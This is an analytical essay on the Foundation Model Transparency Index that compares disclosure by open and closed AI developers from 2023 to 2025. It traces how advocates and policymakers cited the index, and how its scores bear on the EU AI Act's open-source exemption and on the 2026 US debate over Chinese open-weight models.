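In 2024, when open and closed developers had equal median downstream scores, the average downstream score across all companies rose to 65%. Clearer policies accounted for much of the rise. The average score for model behaviour policies went from 23% to 69%. Companies can improve here with fairly little effort, since they need only state whether they have a policy and how they enforce it. They could also earn credit for disclosing a failure. OpenAI's total score rose by one point that year, when its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate.

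Impact remained nearly as opaque as before, with an average score of 15%. At least one company now earned the point for redress, but still none disclosed affected sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geography, the only four indicators in the index that no company met.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of information sharing. A developer generally doesn't know how people use its model unless whoever offers the model to them monitors its use and shares the information. Even closed developers may not see all use of their models, because some reach users through other firms' products. But a lack of information sharing doesn't explain why companies with large services of their own published no usage statistics.

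The median closed developer still outscored the median open developer in six subdomains: Risks, Model Mitigations, Trustworthiness, Distribution, Usage Policy and Model Behavior Policy. (The paper says five but lists these six.) It led by two points on usage policies and one on behaviour policies, though the researchers note that only one or two companies produced such differences. They also found that open developers often missed points on mitigations because they didn't explicitly say they had applied none. As in 2023, closed developers led partly because they filled in the form more thoroughly.

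Twelve of the 14 developers described their models' risks, but only five reported adequate tests for unintentional harms such as bias, and only four for intentional harms such as fraud.

### Use and impact in 2025

The seven Impact indicators in the 2025 edition require companies to name the main products that use the model, their largest business customers and their largest government contracts. Companies must also report how many monthly users their own products have and how use divides between consumers and businesses, and assess the model's benefits. The edition drops the earlier questions about redress, the number of people affected and the share of each market sector. Geography has moved to a new subdomain, Usage Data, which also covers how much people use the model and for what.

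The new wording partly addresses the EleutherAI objection. The questions about business customers and consumer use apply only to channels "for which the developer has usage data", but the question about geography still covers all forms of use. Another new subdomain, Post-deployment Monitoring, covers things an open developer can usually control, such as whether it threatens legal action against outside researchers who test its model in good faith.

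The new questions did not make developers much more open. Wan and colleagues find that usage data and impact are again among the most opaque topics, along with training data and computing power.

Open developers' lead in 2025 depends on IBM when three upstream subdomains (Data Acquisition, Data Properties and Compute) are excluded. These subdomains contain 26 of the 100 indicators. On the other 74 (36 downstream, 30 about the model and eight upstream), open developers averaged 38.6 points and closed developers 31.0. Without IBM, the open average is also 31.0.

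The difference between open and closed developers is clearer among the best-known companies. On the same 74 indicators, the open developers DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba earned 25, 24 and 22 points. Among closed developers, Anthropic earned 43, Google and Amazon 36 each, and OpenAI at least 33. These four were well ahead even though the 74 indicators include the questions about architecture and weights that favour open developers. Of the other closed developers, Writer earned 54, second only to IBM, but Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored 18 or less in the entire index.

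Anthropic's higher score than OpenAI's also suggests that companies that sell access through an API have plenty of choice about what to disclose. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not and missed only two that OpenAI earned, one for rewarding people who report flaws and one for explaining how long the company keeps user data.

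## How the finding bears on policy for open-weight models

When the first edition of the index came out in October 2023, governments were deciding whether to restrict the publication of model weights. President Biden signed an executive order that month asking the Commerce Department for a report on the question, and EU negotiators were settling the final terms of the AI Act. Supporters of open release soon cited the open developers' higher scores. Most of the documents citing these scores had authors who had worked on the index.

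### Who cited the comparison

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2023) makes the most direct use of the finding. This policy brief counts transparency among three main benefits of open models, cites the 20-point gap, and says open developers did better on "each part of the supply chain". That is true of the averages, though the downstream lead was small and came largely from Amazon's low score. The brief also warns that companies disclose little about their models' effects on society. Six people behind the index co-wrote it: Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre, Daniel Zhang and Percy Liang. Liang also co-founded Together AI, one of the open developers the brief names.

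Two months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the point more carefully. It cites the index as showing that major open developers tend to be more transparent, but adds that releasing a model's weights does not guarantee disclosure about data, labour, energy or the model's effects. Its 25 authors include employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which the index had scored, and of EleutherAI, which had published the critique of the index four months earlier.

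In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that wrote the report for the president, asked for public comments. Stanford HAI (2024) published a response by 21 researchers, several of them from the index team, who pointed out that open developers led on nine of 13 major dimensions. They also repeated the warning that releasing weights alone does not guarantee full transparency.

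Hugging Face (2024) cited the index to support a stronger claim, that releasing weights has historically been a catalyst for projects that prioritise transparency. The index is poor evidence for this because it cannot show whether the release of weights came before or after the commitment to transparency. Hugging Face was also one of the three open companies that the index had scored.

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) makes a similar case, calling transparency a valuable by-product of open systems, but its passage on transparency doesn't cite the index's scores. It warns that transparency alone does not make anyone accountable and recommends paying for independent evaluators.

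Any influence on the outcome is hard to trace. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which NTIA published in July 2024, drew on 332 comments and many meetings. Its main recommendations do not depend on the finding that open developers disclose more.

Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the index's 2023 edition into the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and into the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress, but they offer no evidence for either claim. Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the US bill in December 2023. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure standards for foundation models, but Congress did not pass it. The bill's subject and timing make some influence plausible. However, the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act already required a public summary of copyrighted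 training data in June 2023, four months before the index existed. If the index did shape these texts, its list of questions probably influenced them more than its comparison of open and closed companies.

### Transparency as an argument for open release

Supporters of open release use "transparency" in two senses, one of which is the ability to examine a model directly. Anyone with the weights can test the model without the developer's permission and keep the same version for as long as an experiment requires, whereas closed developers regularly retire theirs. Kapoor and colleagues also mention research on simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which the safety filters on most closed models would block.

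The other is disclosure, or what a company publishes about its data, workers, energy use and so on. The index mostly measures disclosure. A developer gets only a few points for making its model available for outsiders to examine, and none for what they find.

The argument from disclosure is roughly that if governments restrict open weights, the public will have less of the information it needs to hold AI companies to account, because open developers publish more of it. The index supports the claim that open developers publish more, at least about how models are built. But the argument also depends on releasing weights making companies disclose more, and the index doesn't show that. A company barred from publishing weights could still list its data sources, and Writer discloses a great deal about a model whose weights it has not released.

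A government that wants disclosure can also require it of every developer. NTIA recommended encouraging, and if appropriate compelling, audits and disclosures for both open and closed models. This seems more dependable than hoping that open release will bring disclosure. Whatever the index shows, the better argument for open weights is that people can examine the model directly, which a closed developer can't offer by publishing more documents.

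### Why disclosure scores can't settle the dispute over misuse

People who favour restrictions mostly worry about what others will do with the weights. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, at far lower cost than building a new model. The developer usually can't see this happening. It also can't take the model back, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep passing them on. Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. NTIA notes that users can get round closed models' safeguards too, but that the developers of closed models have more ways to respond.

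Defenders of open release reply that what matters is marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Stanford HAI's response reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found persuasive evidence of marginal risk for only one, child sexual abuse material. In their own preliminary assessment, the researchers also found considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, but judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. NTIA likewise concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights or permanently ruling out restrictions, and it recommended monitoring.

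Newer evidence casts doubt on the 2024 judgement that open models add little cyberattack risk. In a November 2026 report written with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees say the Zhipu model's safeguards can be removed with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

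No score on the index could settle the policy question for open-weight models. The index gives a point for publishing a risk evaluation, whatever the evaluation finds, so a company that thoroughly documents a dangerous model will outscore one that discloses nothing about a harmless model. A perfect score of 100 also would not let a developer recall released weights or see who is using them.

The scores show how much the public can learn about a developer's safety work, and the best-known open developers do badly. The 2025 edition has ten indicators on risks and on measures to reduce them. Among open developers, IBM earned nine of these points, AI21 Labs six, DeepSeek two, Meta one and Alibaba none. Among closed developers, Anthropic and OpenAI earned seven each, while Midjourney and xAI earned none. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and published the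 results at release.

The low scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are a problem for a policy that relies on monitoring. A closed developer can restrict access or change the model if it discovers a problem after release, but an open developer has to find the problem beforehand, so evidence of testing before release matters more. The low scores show that outsiders can't check whether these companies ran the tests, but don't prove that the companies skipped them.

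### Open-washing

Some critics accept that openness is valuable but doubt that companies practise it. They call it "open-washing" when a company claims the benefits of openness, including lighter regulation, while withholding most of what others would need to study or rebuild its model. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse made this case in 2024 in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI*. They graded more than 45 systems on 14 dimensions of openness and concluded that many supposedly open-source models were "open weight" at best, usually because developers withheld the training data.

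David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West argue that even a well-documented model doesn't give its users the computing power that large companies control. Stanford HAI's response cites their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)* when it concedes that open models are unlikely to make the markets for computing and specialised hardware less concentrated.

The 2025 scores allow a rough test of the complaint about data. Seventeen indicators cover how a company obtained its training data and what the data contain. The table lists the points each company earned on these indicators, calculated from the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish.

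| Open developers | Points (of 17) | Closed developers | Points (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 17 | Writer | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | Google | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | Anthropic | 3 |
| Alibaba | 3 | Amazon | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | OpenAI | 1 |
| | | Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 |

The critics are largely right about Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose disclosures about data resemble Google's and Anthropic's more than IBM's. Companies share code even more rarely than information about data. IBM was the only one of the 13 to release code that lets others train and run its model, so the other four open developers published weights without it.

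But the index cannot show that any of these companies is open-washing, because it does not score what they claim. A company that calls its model "open-weight" but withholds the training data has not misled anyone. The index also leaves out universities and non-profit groups, which do some of the most open work. Bommasani and colleagues name EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI as developers that tend to publish their training data. So although the 2025 scores are a fair test of commercial open-weight developers, they are a poor guide to how transparent an open model can be.

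Fear of lawsuits is one reason companies keep their training data secret. Bommasani and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, since a developer that publishes its data runs a greater legal risk than a rival that hides the same material. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may sometimes help. Such a rule would put companies that hide their data in the same position as those that publish it, which merely urging openness would not do.

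### The EU AI Act's exemption

The EU AI Act partly treats openness as a substitute for documentation. Its rules for general-purpose AI models (roughly, foundation models) took effect on 2 August 2025. They exempt free and open-source models from some duties, unless a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

| Duty | Intended reader | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
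|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing, computing power and energy | Regulators, on request | Lifted | Applies |
| Documentation of abilities and limits | Companies building on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | None specified | Applies | Applies |
| Summary of training data | The public | Applies | Applies |
| Risk assessment, incident reporting and security | Mainly regulators | Does not apply | Applies |

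To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, modify and share it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that restrict users above a certain size. Meta's licence for Llama requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Meta probably doesn't qualify, although the index counts it as open.

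The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. IBM reported 5.66 × 10²³ for one training run, about an eighteenth of that threshold. None of the other four open developers in the 2025 edition disclosed a figure. Outsiders can still make a rough estimate if they know the size of the training data, because training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter for each unit of text. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed the size of their data, but AI21 Labs did not. Even that one disclosure can help the public check whether a developer is entitled to an exemption.

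*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) describes the exemption as a way to protect open-source developers from responsibility for what others do with their models. The Act's preamble gives another reason, which is that models released with their weights and with information on architecture and use already ensure a high level of transparency. It adds that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, so the copyright and data duties remain.

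The index strongly supports that last decision. It also partly supports the rest of the reasoning, since all five open developers in 2025 described their model's architecture and no closed developer did so in enough detail. But the exemption also lifts the duty to document computing power, energy use and testing, and the weights reveal little about any of these. IBM was the only open developer to publish the energy used in training. A developer that qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to publish that figure or prepare it for regulators.

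This supports narrowing the exemption, but not conclusively. The duties it lifts concern documents for regulators and business customers, while the index measures public disclosure, so ending the exemption might not raise any company's score. The exemption may also be worth having because it spares small developers paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues argue that rules on AI often weigh more heavily on open developers, who tend to have less money than the largest closed companies. The index doesn't measure the cost of compliance. A narrower exemption could still spare small research groups while requiring large companies to provide figures on energy and testing.

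The 2025 paper discloses that Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. In that year's index, companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that did not. Without IBM, the only open developer to sign, the gap falls to about four points. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code had affected disclosure yet, because it came out while they were still scoring. Open developers may also have less reason to sign, since the exemption frees some of them from duties the code covers.

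The requirement to publish a summary of training data is more likely to change the scores. It applies to both open and closed developers, whether or not they signed the code, and Wan and colleagues matched their questions about data to the EU's template for the summary. They expected scores to rise in 2026. The Act allows penalties from 2 August 2026 but gives developers until August 2027 to make older models comply. All the flagship models in the 2025 edition date from before the rules took effect, so the later deadline applies to them. Without a newer edition, the index cannot yet show whether the law has worked.

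### The debate in 2026

American policy has moved away from the questions NTIA asked. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and Congress has since turned to competition with China. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill's sponsors distinguish between open models by country, whereas the 2023 debate was about open weights in general.

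The House report of 20 November 2026 makes the same distinction. Two committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were using these models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming. The committees' chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment through American telephone networks. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen want the United States to build its own open alternatives to the Chinese models.

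The chairmen's objections concern security and dependence. They argue that China subsidises cheap models to make foreign companies rely on them, and that its developers copied abilities from American models. The title of the official announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". Better disclosure would not answer these objections. Even if DeepSeek published everything the index covers, the chairmen would still object that the company answers to Beijing.

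Part of the House Homeland Security Committee's report does concern transparency. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. The committee finds much of this use hard to track, and it groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". The index covers whether developers disclose which other models theirs derive from, and all five open developers did so adequately in 2025. But it scores the companies that develop foundation models, not the many firms that build products on them, so it can't be used to trace where a Chinese model ends up. It also has no score for Zhipu, which did not answer the researchers' invitation.

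Meta's doubts about open release have also centred on safety. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He did not cite Meta's falling transparency score as a reason. Meta had argued for years that openness makes AI safer, so his statement was a change of tone.
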